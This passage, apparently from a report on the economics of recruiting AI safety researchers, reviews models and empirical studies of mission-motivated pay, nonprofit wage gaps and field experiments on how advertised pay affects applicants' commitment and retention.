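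A change of mission after hiring hurts the employer most when the job market is strong. Suppose the change lowers the worker's θ from 0.3 to 0.1, while the employer still values success at 0.6. With a weak outside offer, the bonus rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the employer's gain falls by about 40 percent. With a commercial payoff of 0.6, the bonus must rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and the gain falls by two-thirds. With a payoff of 0.75, the employer could afford to keep the worker under the old mission but not under the new one.

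Besley and Ghatak see this pattern in British public services. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's efforts to change the mission of public bodies lowered motivation in the 1980s, but unemployment was high and the effect on pay incentives was small. In the 1990s, full employment and higher private wages pushed public employers to consider pay schemes like those of companies. Besley and Ghatak give no data, so this illustrates the model but does not test it. They also expect the damage to fade as people who like the new mission replace those who preferred the old one.

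Staff attached to a mission can also hinder good changes. An improvement that raises π by 0.10 but lowers θ by 0.15 leaves the employer worse off, because the employer's gain depends on π + θ. Besley and Ghatak offer this as one reason public bureaucracies often seem conservative. A safety organisation that needed to drop an outdated line of research could have the same difficulty.

### Evidence from nonprofit hospitals

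Besley and Ghatak's main evidence comes from American hospitals, where nonprofits and companies do similar work. They cite several studies, including Ballou and Weisbrod's *Managerial rewards and the behavior of for-profit, governmental, and nonprofit organizations* (2003), which found that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses, relative to base salary, when they pay managers. Ballou and Weisbrod pointed out that compensating differentials could explain lower pay at nonprofits but not weaker bonuses. The motivated-agent model explains both, because a manager who cares about patients needs less reward for good results. But nonprofit hospitals may also pay smaller bonuses because good care is harder to measure than profit.

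*Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?* studies about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996, when health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurance plans that try to control the cost of care, were spreading. It reports that as HMOs gained ground, more top executives left and hospitals tied executives' pay more closely to profit, though the link had been very weak on average. Besley and Ghatak interpret the change in pay as the effect of a better outside offer. In their view, managed care made for-profit hospitals more profitable, so nonprofits had to offer managers stronger incentives to keep them.

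Other explanations seem at least as likely. The extra departures were mostly at less profitable hospitals, which looks more like boards replacing managers who lost money than competitors hiring them away. An earlier version of the study, *Does Managed Care Change the Mission of Nonprofit Hospitals?* (Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, 2000), found that public donations fell as HMOs spread, and described this as consistent with donors believing that the mission had weakened. In the model, a weaker mission would also lead to stronger bonuses, even if outside pay stayed the same. All of this evidence is about executives, whose jobs and pay differ greatly from researchers'.

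### Low pay as a screen for commitment

The employer in the model knows each worker's θ and uses it to pay the most committed people the least. Real employers usually have to guess who is committed, which makes good matching harder. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) models teams in which employers cannot see motivation, and finds that motivated workers do not all end up working together.

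Some economists have argued that low pay can reveal who is committed. In *The Economics of Vocation* (2003), Heyes defines a nurse with a vocation as someone who enjoys the job and gives better care than any contract could enforce. Such a nurse will accept a lower wage than one with the same outside offer and no vocation. Heyes proves that raising the wage therefore lowers the proportion of nurses with a vocation, for a broad family of distributions of outside pay.

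To apply the same argument to safety researchers, suppose 100 people have a vocation worth $200,000 to each of them, 100 have none, and outside offers in each group are spread evenly from $0 to $1 million. At a salary of $300,000, 50 people with a vocation apply and 30 without. At $500,000, 70 with a vocation apply and 50 without. The share with a vocation falls from 63 to 58 percent, but their number rises by 20. The share matters to a small organisation that picks applicants at random, while the number matters to a field that needs as many committed people as possible.

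Heyes's case holds only if the employer cannot tell who has a vocation and cannot write the extra quality into a contract. Heyes accepts that raising pay to relieve a shortage does less harm as either condition weakens. Heyes also recommends giving nurses more time with patients, because only those with a vocation get extra satisfaction from it. A safety organisation could similarly attract committed researchers by giving them more time for research and less administration.

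The economists Nelson and Folbre (2006) rejected the argument for low wages in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*. They argued that a vocation does not guarantee skill, and that good nursing depends heavily on clinical and technical knowledge. Some caring nurses also need a well-paid job because they have families to support. Pay can strengthen motivation when people take it as recognition. They added that Heyes's reasoning, taken to an extreme, would favour a hospital run entirely by volunteers. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, notes that the predicted harm from higher wages conflicts with empirical evidence.

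The remark about volunteers is a little unfair, since in Heyes's model a lower wage also drives away committed people and leaves the hospital short of staff. The objections about skill and family needs are much stronger. A researcher who accepts $150,000 may be very committed, but may also have savings, a high-earning partner or no offer from a lab. Low pay selects for all of these, but the employer wants only the commitment. An equally committed researcher with children and an expensive mortgage may never apply.

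*Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2002) adds the risk that a post stays empty. In its model, an employer advertises one job, and each potential applicant has only some chance of seeing the advertisement. Suppose ten very committed researchers would apply at $200,000, another 30 who are somewhat less committed would apply at $300,000, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeing the advertisement.

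| Salary and method of selection | Chance of filling the post | Chance of hiring a very committed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 40% | 40% |
| $300,000, choosing at random | 87% | 22% |
| $300,000, choosing the most committed applicant | 87% | 40% |

If the employer cannot recognise commitment, the higher salary more than doubles its chance of filling the post but nearly halves its chance of getting one of the ten. For an employer that can recognise commitment, the higher salary costs more but does not harm selection. Delfgaauw and Dur show that the harm also disappears when applicants can credibly prove their motivation, because they all have a reason to prove it. Safety employers may be able to learn a good deal from what applicants have already done, such as unpaid research or turning down better-paid work. Better evidence of this kind weakens the case for using low pay as a screen.

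Their model also implies that an employer able to recognise commitment must promise a minimum salary in advance. Otherwise it would take full advantage of people's dedication by offering each person the lowest salary they would accept. Applicants would expect this, and nobody would go to the trouble of applying. The salary ranges that METR and the AI Security Institute print in their advertisements could serve as such a promise, at least for new recruits.

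### Why the ablest may leave first

Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, but Bond and Glode (2014) drop that assumption in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*. Their setting resembles AI safety because financial regulators need much the same skills as the bankers they oversee.

In their numerical example, a highly skilled worker succeeds two-thirds of the time and a less skilled one a third of the time, in either job. A successful banking project is worth 300, so banks pay the two types 200 and 100 on average. Both types enjoy regulation more than banking, and this is worth 50 to each worker after subtracting what they could gain from misconduct as a banker. A regulator can therefore hire a highly skilled person for 150 and a less skilled one for 50. The highly skilled person is twice as productive but costs three times as much, so the regulator hires less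 skilled people first, and the job that people enjoy more ends up with the weaker staff.

A boom makes this worse. Suppose the regulator has a budget of 3,000 and only 20 less skilled workers are available. Agencies compete for them until a unit of pay buys the same output from either type, so the less skilled workers earn 75 each. The regulator can employ all 20 of them, plus ten highly skilled workers at 150 each. If banking payoffs then double, and the net enjoyment of regulation stays at 50, highly skilled workers need 350 and less skilled workers need 150. The regulator now spends its whole budget on the 20 less skilled workers, all ten highly skilled workers leave, and the number of successful investigations halves.

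Bond and Glode prove the general version of this result. When banking payoffs rise, the most skilled regulators leave, and misconduct by bankers increases. A larger budget would bring in more regulators, but bankers would still be more skilled on average.

The regulator would have no reason to prefer weaker staff if staff got satisfaction only from successful investigations, the case discussed earlier in which motivation depends on output. But Bond and Glode show that any fixed benefit larger than the expected gain from misconduct restores that preference, as long as success is worth no more to an individual regulator than a banker's success is worth to the bank. Most safety researchers probably get some satisfaction simply from being on what they see as the right side, so a government institute has reason to expect its most capable staff to be the hardest to keep.

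In the model, two weaker workers can also replace one stronger one. This assumption may be reasonable for routine checks but seems doubtful for inventing a new test of a frontier model. If only highly skilled people can do the work, the regulator has to pay 350 or leave it undone.

Bond and Glode also consider a version of their model in which young regulators build up skills and those who become highly skilled move to banks in mid-career. The prospect of such a move helps attract them to regulation, so closing the "revolving door" would force agencies to pay young recruits more. For an AI institute, a rule against joining a lab afterwards might keep some experienced researchers but put off some of the most promising applicants.

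## Wage and job-offer data on how much pay people give up

Models of motivated work take the value workers place on a mission as given, so its size has to come from data. Wage records usually show the job a person took but not the one they turned down, so economists have to estimate the rejected offer from the pay of people who seem similar. Most disputes in this literature are about whether those people really are similar.

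### Several offers to the same scientist

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by collecting all the offers. In 1998 and 1999, Stern surveyed PhD biologists, mostly postdoctoral researchers, who were looking for permanent research jobs and would consider employers outside universities. Sixty-six of them had at least two research offers. They had 166 offers in total, of which 123 had enough detail to analyse salaries. The average salary was just over $60,000.

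When Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, offers from employers that let their scientists publish had salaries about 24 percent lower (a coefficient of −0.27 on the logarithm of salary). The working paper's abstract gives the average discount as 25 percent, and the journal version's abstract reports the same relationship without a percentage.

The discount disappears if one ignores who received which offer. Across all the offers, salaries were about 3 percent higher at employers that allowed publishing, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stern attributes this to these employers pursuing better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. Suppose an able biologist is offered $80,000 by a firm that forbids publishing and $61,000 by one that allows it, while a weaker biologist would be offered $60,000 and $46,000 by the same two firms. If firms that allow publishing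 mostly make offers to able biologists, and firms that forbid it mostly make offers to weaker ones, their average offers will be close to $61,000 and $60,000. The averages would then show no discount, even though each biologist would have to give up about 24 percent of their pay to publish.

The same thing could happen in AI safety. If a nonprofit attracts stronger researchers than the average lab does, the gap between the two employers' salaries understates what its staff have given up. A director could learn more by asking staff what other offers they had.

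Stern's sample is small for such a large conclusion. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimated discount for being allowed to publish depends on roughly a dozen that did not. That discount also became smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs. The results were more robust when Stern used a five-point scale of how strongly an employer rewards publication. Offers from employers at the top of the scale paid about 20 percent less than offers from those at the bottom, and pay was lower at the top with or without controls for the individual.

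### The price of giving up publication

An average discount can hide large differences between people, since some would give up no pay and others almost any amount. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The difference between a person's answers is how much salary they would give up to be able to publish.

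The answers varied widely. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) extended the work to more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not have given it up for almost any amount of money. A few people in the earlier survey seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

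This is hard to reconcile with Stern's 25 percent. Employers that ban publishing only have to pay enough extra to attract the last worker they need, and few of the jobs in Stern's data had a ban. If a third of candidates don't mind a ban, they could fill all of those jobs without extra pay. Stern's postdocs may have cared more about publishing than PhD candidates heading for industry, or the dozen offers that banned publishing may have been unusual.

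Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that abler scientists would give up more pay to be able to publish, but also expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. By analogy, a safety nonprofit might hire a brilliant researcher for less than they could earn elsewhere and still have to pay them more than anyone else on its staff.

People also had different reasons for wanting to publish. Some wanted to advance science, and others wanted publications that would lead to a better-paid job. Sauermann and Roach point out that the second group may later ask for more money or leave. At least until a lab makes an offer, a junior researcher who accepts a nonprofit salary to build a reputation can look just as committed as a colleague who is there for the mission.

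The survey's main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical, and it is easier to say one would refuse an extra $50,000 than to refuse it.

### Nonprofit pay: mission, ability or industry

Studies of nonprofit pay cover far more people than studies of job offers. *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (Preston, 1989) used two national data sets on American white-collar workers and found that managers and professionals at nonprofits earned about 18 percent less than their counterparts at companies, while clerical and sales workers earned about 5 percent less. Preston theorized that people accept lower wages for the chance to provide wider benefits to society. The data did not record which employers were nonprofits, so Preston had to infer it.

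Using 1990 census data on 4.1 million private-sector employees, Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?*, found either no pay difference across the whole economy or a slight advantage for nonprofit workers. Pay gaps within particular industries were significant, but they favoured nonprofit workers about as often as they favoured company workers.

In *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector* (2000), Ruhm and Borkoski used a large household survey from 1994 to 1998 and found that nonprofit workers earned 11 percent less per week than company workers of similar age, education and background. The gap vanished when they compared people in the same industry. In the published version (2003), they concluded that competitive markets set nonprofit pay, without any "labor donations" from staff.

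However, comparing people within an industry may hide the pay they give up to do that industry's work. Suppose everyone who works in homeless shelters earns 15 percent less than they could elsewhere, because they like helping homeless people. A comparison of nonprofit and for-profit shelters would find no gap. Ruhm and Borkoski expected a smaller gap within narrow industries, since organisations that do the same work probably do similar amounts of good. Their result is good evidence that workers place little value on an employer's nonprofit status, but weaker evidence about how much they value the work. For safety researchers, the important comparison is between safety work and commercial AI work, which is closer to a comparison across industries.

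Nonprofits may also pay generously because their managers can't keep the profits and so have less reason to hold wages down. This could cancel out workers' willingness to accept less pay for the mission, leaving no pay gap.

Researchers have also struggled to settle whether lower pay in mission-driven jobs reflects workers' preferences or their ability. In 1983 Burton Weisbrod found that public interest lawyers earned 20 percent less than lawyers in private practice, knew it, and expected the gap to last. He attributed it to their preferences. In 1988 John Goddeeris reanalysed the same data and concluded that, given their personal characteristics, these lawyers would have earned no more at a profit-seeking firm. Ruhm and Borkoski review both studies and treat the question as unresolved.

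One way to hold ability constant is to follow people who change jobs. Ruhm and Borkoski used this method and estimated a nonprofit pay penalty of only 2 to 4 percent. Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017) found no substantive penalty for men or women who switched sectors, even though Preston had reported the 18 percent gap almost 30 years earlier.

A serious flaw in these surveys is that many people do not know whether their employer is a nonprofit. Johnston and Johnston (2020), in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?*, found that 72 percent of health-care workers in Florida's official records worked at nonprofit hospitals, but only 43 percent said so in a survey. They instead used the official records, which covered the state's whole workforce from 2003 to 2012 and included about 178,000 moves between nonprofits and companies. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5 percent less on average, but differences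 between the workers accounted for four-fifths of that gap. The same person earned about 1 percent less at a nonprofit than at a company.

The penalty was larger than average for highly paid work, at 10 percent at the 95th percentile of earnings. It was 13 percent in legal aid, while nonprofit childcare centres paid 5 percent more than commercial ones. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016), in *Compensation and Intrinsic Motivation in Nonprofit and For-Profit Organizations*, similarly found that nonprofits in California paid less than companies and that the gap grew with skill. This may be because skilled people care more about the mission or have more control over it. Johnston and Johnston suggest that the penalty at the top may also exist because American tax authorities can fine nonprofit boards that approve "unreasonable" pay.

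Their records also lack information on hours, benefits and the difficulty of the work. And data on movers contain few pay cuts as large as 60 percent, because people who would have to take such a cut to join a nonprofit usually stay in their jobs.

Surveys that do not follow individuals still show a modest nonprofit pay gap. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics article, estimates the gap at 4 to 7 percent between 1994 and 2022, after controlling for workers' characteristics. According to the article, the gap depends on the marginal worker, the one only just willing to take a nonprofit job at the pay offered, so many others might have accepted far less.

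A study in *The Accounting Review* found that many nonprofit chief executives took pay cuts when rising state minimum wages put their organisations under financial pressure (Temple University, 2025). The cuts were larger where the researchers expected the executive to believe more strongly in the cause. This suggests that some people value the mission at well above the pay they currently give up. However, chief executives have unusual control over their organisations, and boards may have pressed some of them to accept the cuts.

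### Employers that people see as good or harmful

Mission can affect pay inside ordinary companies too. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used Swedish records that link workers to their employers. People in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned roughly a tenth less than similar workers elsewhere, and the gap was wider among the highly skilled. Some of the gap could come from other differences between sectors, such as profits or working conditions.

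Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020) studied the opposite case in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*. Using surveys, labour-market data and laboratory experiments, they found that work people consider immoral pays more, and that those who mind it least tend to take it. The experiments help rule out some other explanations for the higher pay, but their stakes are much lower than those of a career choice. A safety researcher who thinks it wrong to build more capable models might want extra pay to join an AI lab, though the lab may be able to hire others without it.

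In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) varied what workers in two online labour marketplaces knew about an employer while keeping the job the same. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for less money, and the best performers lowered their requests the most. However, the jobs were short, so the total pay they gave up was small.

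Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up their own firm for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* and hired real workers. Advertising the work as socially oriented brought in 25 percent more applicants, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36 percent. It also attracted more productive people. If the same relationship held at lower wages, the firm could have offered about a quarter less and still received as many applications as it did without the social message. That is close to Stern's figure, but it concerns who applies for a temporary job at ordinary wages. People may feel differently after several years in a job, when they have a much better offer.

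### Recent evidence on AI researchers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. From 2001 to 2010, male AI researchers at universities earned about 18 percent less on average than those in industry, and women about 10 percent less. From 2011 to 2021, the gaps were 41 percent for men and 32 percent for women. Part of the increase may reflect a growing share of PhD students and part-time teachers in the university figures.

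The gap is much larger among the highest earners. In 2021, the best-paid 1 percent in industry earned about $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1 percent at universities. The academics earned a fifth as much, down from half in 2001. They could not necessarily have gotten industry's highest salaries, though, so the gap doesn't show that they gave up 80 percent of what they could have earned.

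Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Those who left ended up with earnings 63 percent higher relative to those who stayed in academia. For scientists in general, the figure was 23 percent. If the academic movers could have had the same industry jobs, they gave up about 39 percent of their potential pay. But the records don't include refused offers, so nobody knows how many of them had that choice.

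For those who did leave, the 63 percent is closer to an upper limit on what it took to attract them, since many might have gone for less. Some of it may also have made up for lost freedom to publish, as the leavers wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year after the move.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared first-time authors whose papers were accepted or rejected at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes the reviews of both. Among authors with similar reviews and job histories, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two.

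Male students whose papers were accepted became more likely to join a top firm, while female students became more likely to get a tenure-track university post. The men and women may have wanted different jobs, or the firms may have recruited men more actively. The study has no data on individual offers, so it can't measure how much pay either group would give up for the jobs they preferred.

Some scientists stay in academia even when they have an attractive offer from industry. Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025), in *Matching or Clashing*, surveyed 469 scientists in Germany and checked where they worked about three and a half years later. Wanting to leave academia was the strongest predictor of going to industry. Scientists who already wanted to leave were more likely to go if they had an offer, but those who had an offer and no wish to leave were the least likely to go, even compared with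 those who had neither. This may be because companies approached people with excellent academic prospects. The study does not estimate how much pay anyone refused, and probably few of the offers were several times a professor's salary.

### From small gaps to large ones

The table applies each discount to an outside offer of $1 million a year, Epoch AI's estimate of a typical frontier-lab researcher's pay. The last three rows show current pay at some employers of safety researchers or people with similar skills.

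| Comparison | Share of pay given up | What is left of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Johnston, average job changer | 1% | $990,000 |
| Ruhm and Borkoski, job changers | 2–4% | $960,000–$980,000 |
| Johnston and Johnston, legal aid | 13% | $870,000 |
| Preston, managers and professionals | 18% | $820,000 |
| Stern, permission to publish | 25% | $750,000 |
| Akcigit and colleagues, academic movers | up to 39% | $610,000 |
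| METR, middle of its advertised range | 61% | $394,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, top of its range | 81% | $193,000 |
| US postdoctoral researcher | 95% | $50,000 |

Even METR would need its staff to give up more than twice the share of pay that Stern's biologists did. Percentages understate the difference, because each further cut comes out of a smaller salary. In the log units used earlier for satisfaction from a mission, Stern's estimate is 0.27. A researcher would need 0.93 to choose the middle of METR's salary range over a $1 million offer, and 1.64 to choose the UK institute's top salary, about six times Stern's figure. The cuts are smaller for researchers whose outside offers are well below $1 million.

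This does not mean that everyone at these employers is about to leave. A study of a 25 percent pay gap can show how many people accept a 25 percent cut, but not how many would accept 60 percent. For example, two groups of 100 researchers might each keep 80 people at a 25 percent cut, so the study's data would be identical for both. In the first group, none of the 80 would accept a cut of more than 30 percent. In the second, their limits are spread evenly between 25 and 95 percent. At a 60 percent cut, the first group would have nobody left, while the second would still have 40 people, and about 17 at 80 percent.

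It is also unclear whether to apply Stern's result as a percentage or a dollar amount. The biologists accepted about $60,000, roughly $19,000 less than they could otherwise have earned, for a job where they could publish. For someone with a $1 million offer, the equivalent sacrifice would be $19,000 before adjusting for inflation if the amount is fixed, or about $240,000 if the percentage is fixed. The salaries in the data don't vary enough to show which is right.

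The studies also measure the value of different things, such as freedom to publish. Some researchers might value preventing a catastrophe far more than that. But researchers who move to a lab's safety team give up less of the mission, so less extra pay may be enough to persuade them.

Very large offers also make a temporary move worthwhile. If safety work pays $200,000 and a lab pays $1 million, one year at the lab pays as much as five years in safety work. A committed researcher could leave for two or three years, save most of the money and come back. With a 10 percent pay gap, there would be little point in doing this. Researchers who leave might not return, though. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the AI researchers who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years.

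## Field experiments on pay, applicants and staying

An employer that decides at random where to advertise higher pay can see whom the higher pay attracts, which wage records can't show. Economists have run such trials with governments and charities in several poorer countries that were hiring hundreds of people for the same job. If low pay screens for commitment, as Heyes argued about nurses, advertisements offering higher pay should attract less committed applicants. Of the three trials that tested this most directly, only one clearly found that they did.

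### Higher salaries in Mexico

In 2011 Mexico's federal government sought to hire 350 community development agents for 167 poor municipalities, some of them troubled by drug cartels. The agents would identify the public services a community lacked and try to get them provided. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the recruitment in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. The programme randomly assigned 65 localities to a wage offer of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and another 41 to an offer of 3,750 pesos. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that included an IQ test, a personality test and a standard questionnaire on public service motivation.

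The higher salary attracted more able applicants. Their previous jobs had paid about 820 pesos a month more than those of applicants offered the lower salary, and they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test. The number of applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos roughly doubled, from three per locality to six.

Applicants at the higher salary also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations. But about 51 percent of them had done charity work in the past year, compared with 60 percent at the lower salary, although the two groups were equally likely to have volunteered. People applying for a public job have a reason to sound public-spirited, and more reason if it pays better. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs that this had affected the answers and found none. On balance, the trial gives little support to the idea that a salary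 one-third higher attracts less committed people.

Their explanation is that people who care more about public service may also have better outside offers. Suppose one person could earn 4,000 pesos elsewhere and would give up 500 of them for public service, while another could earn 6,000 and would give up 1,500. The first needs a salary of 3,500 and the second needs 4,500. At 3,750 pesos, only the less committed person applies. At 5,000 pesos both do, and the average amount applicants would give up for public service doubles from 500 to 1,000 pesos. The argument works only if more committed people's outside pay is higher by more than the extra amount they would give up. If outside pay and commitment were unrelated, higher pay would lower average motivation in the same model.

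Nobody knows which case describes AI safety researchers. In Sauermann and Roach's survey, more capable scientists would have given up more pay to be able to publish, which suggests that the Mexican pattern is at least possible.

Higher pay also filled more posts. The programme chose candidates at random from the applicants who passed the IQ test. Of those chosen, 43 percent took the job at the lower salary and 58 percent at the higher one. Few people in either group refused outright. Most of the difference came from candidates the programme could no longer reach three or four weeks after the exam, some of whom had probably found other work. The higher salary also attracted about 26 percent more applicants, though the increase was not statistically significant. Combining the two effects, a salary one-third higher would let the programme hire about 70 percent more people.

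Pay mattered most for unattractive postings. At the lower salary, each extra 10 kilometres between a candidate's home and the assigned municipality reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points. At the higher salary, distance made almost no difference. The study did not track how well the agents worked or how long they stayed after hiring.

### Career prospects in Zambia

A trial in Zambia followed its recruits, but it varied the promise of a career rather than the salary. In 2010 the government created the post of community health assistant and sought two for each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020) randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One emphasised service to family and neighbours, and the other emphasised promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. Those jobs paid more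 (a nurse started on $530 a month and a health assistant on $290), but neither poster mentioned pay.

Everyone hired then trained for a year and heard the same facts about promotion. After the training, the two groups had similar views of the job's benefits, so any later difference in their work should have come mainly from who had applied.

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how closely they identified with it. The average score was 2.34 with the career poster and 2.51 with the community poster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was among weaker applicants, while the three applicants with the best exam results in each community were about equally prosocial under either poster.

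An example shows why this might happen. Suppose that nobody values the mission at more than $200 a month, and that abler people can earn more elsewhere. If the job is worth $290 a month apart from the mission, the ablest applicant could earn $490 elsewhere and values the mission at $200. If better prospects raise the job's worth to $350, the ablest applicant could earn $550 elsewhere and still values the mission at $200. But people who could earn $400 elsewhere would now apply if they valued the mission at only $50, down from $110. The average applicant may therefore become less committed while the best applicants stay as committed as before.

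Who gets hired then matters a great deal. Local panels gave most weight to skill, and the people they chose had the same average prosociality, 2.55, under both posters. With random selection, typical scores would have been 2.46 under the career poster and 2.54 under the community poster.

The recruits from the career poster did better work. Over 18 months, they each made 94 more household visits (29 percent) than the other group, which averaged 319, and they organised almost twice as many community meetings. Births at health centres rose by 30 percent relative to the other districts, and the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the other districts' 21 percent. Exam results, ambition and other measured traits explained less than half of the difference in visits, so an employer could not have achieved the same result just by demanding better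 exam results.

Retention was almost identical, with about 82 percent of each group still reporting visits after the first year. Anyone who quit during that year would have owed the government the wages for the months they had not worked, as compensation for the free training. The trial is a weak test of whether ambitious people leave sooner, because staff had to work for two years before they could apply for promotion and the main data cover only 18 months. But few seem to have taken the promised route to promotion even later. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had won places.

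### Advertised earnings in Uganda

In Uganda, higher advertised earnings did discourage committed people from applying. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time community health promoters in villages where it had not worked before. The promoters would visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC paid them no salary but let them sell soap, salt, cooking oil and medicines at a profit.

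Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, varied the advertised pay without changing the job or giving false information, which was possible because existing promoters' earnings varied widely. BRAC randomly assigned one of three leaflets to each of 315 villages. Depending on the village, women read that promoters earned at least 7,000 Ugandan shillings a month, 30,000 on average, or up to 200,000.

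The highest pay figure brought in 36 percent more applicants, according to *Financial Incentives as Signals*, the article later published about the trial. But compared with the lowest figure, it made women who had volunteered in health care 36 percent less likely to apply, and women who had never done so about three times as likely. BRAC tried to choose people who cared about the community and still ended up with less committed staff. Recruits from the high-pay leaflet gave 55 percent less when Deserranno asked them to donate privately to a public health charity.

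A separate experiment with 6,844 women in other villages helps explain why. Women who saw the highest figure were more likely to think promoters took the job to earn money, and less likely to think they did it to improve the community's health. They also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling, but not to work longer or harder.

The high-pay recruits were also more likely to drop out. Over two years, 27 percent of all promoters left, and the dropout rate was 14 percentage points higher among those recruited with the high-pay leaflet than among those recruited with the low-pay one. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes this as a 72 percent higher dropout rate, which implies that about 19 percent of the low-pay recruits and 33 percent of the high-pay recruits left.

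Some of these women probably quit because they earned less than the leaflet had led them to expect. When Deserranno controlled for recruits' prosociality, the gap shrank by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining 60 percent could be due to disappointment, or to differences in commitment that past volunteering and a single donation did not capture.

Results for the middle leaflet also point to disappointment. That leaflet did not make the job seem less social, and it did not significantly discourage committed women from applying, but the dropout rate was 8 points higher than with the low-pay leaflet. Disappointment could explain this, and so could the less committed women the leaflet attracted. An employer that actually paid the higher amount would avoid this disappointment, so it might lose fewer of the people it attracted than BRAC did.

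The low-pay recruits also did more checks on mothers and got better performance reviews. BRAC responded by presenting the role more as volunteering and saying less about earnings. That may attract committed women, but it can also leave villages with no promoter, because BRAC was less likely to fill the post when it used the low-pay leaflet.

### Why the results differ

The table shows the effect of the more generous advertisement in each trial. For Uganda, it compares the high-pay and low-pay leaflets.

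| Trial | What the advertisement varied | Ability | Commitment | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Dal Bó and colleagues | Salary | Higher among applicants | Slightly higher on a questionnaire, but less charity work | Not measured |
| Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues | Emphasis on a career | Higher among recruits | Equal among recruits | Equal |
| Uganda, Deserranno | Expected earnings | No difference in applicants' education | Lower among recruits | Dropout 14 points higher |

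Applicants in Uganda knew little about the job beyond what the leaflet said. They did not know BRAC, the job was new to their villages, and it combined health work with selling, so they could reasonably take a high pay figure as a sign that selling came first. The posts in Mexico and Zambia involved no selling and were with governments that applicants already knew. Deserranno suggests that applicants there therefore learned little about the job's purpose from higher rewards.

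The range of talent also differed. BRAC recruited from small groups of women who had joined its microfinance programme, and the applicants' education did not vary with the leaflet. The higher pay figure was unlikely to attract people with much better outside offers. The career poster in Zambia did reach such people, who in that study's model apply only if they are highly committed.

The Zambian panels also had more choice, interviewing almost five people per post, while BRAC had two or three applicants per post. BRAC's staff did look for commitment, but they could only choose from those who applied. Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere if everyone knows that the job does good, the people hiring can recognise ability, and ability earns more in outside jobs than in this one.

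AI safety clearly meets the last condition, since frontier labs pay enormous premiums for talent. Whether it meets the others depends on the employer. Applicants to METR or the UK AI Security Institute can read their published work, so a raise is unlikely to make them think the job has become commercial. A new company that sells safety tools to the labs is more like BRAC in Uganda, because outsiders may not know whether safety or sales will come first. If it advertises very high pay, it should probably explain exactly what staff will work on. The same could be true of a lab's safety team, since the lab might ask its members to help with products.

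### Pay after hiring

A raise could also change how hard people work once they have the job. Recruitment trials can't easily separate this from the effect on who applies, because people usually work under the terms that attracted them. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, solved this problem in Rwandan primary schools by randomizing twice. They advertised some teaching jobs with a bonus for the best-performing fifth of teachers, and others with a smaller payment to every teacher, at the same average cost. After the new teachers had started, they held a surprise second draw to decide which contract each school would use.

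Teachers who had answered the bonus advertisements were less generous to pupils in a game that measured motivation, but they taught no worse. The bonus contract itself raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year, whichever advertisement the teacher had answered, and did not make teachers more likely to quit.

The bonus depended on performance, unlike most raises meant to keep staff. Indonesia tried an unconditional raise on a large scale when it doubled teachers' base pay. For *Double for Nothing?* (2018), De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues arranged for eligible teachers in 120 of 360 schools to get the money early. The teachers became more satisfied with their income, had less financial stress and were less likely to hold a second job. After two and three years, their pupils had learned no more than pupils in the other schools.

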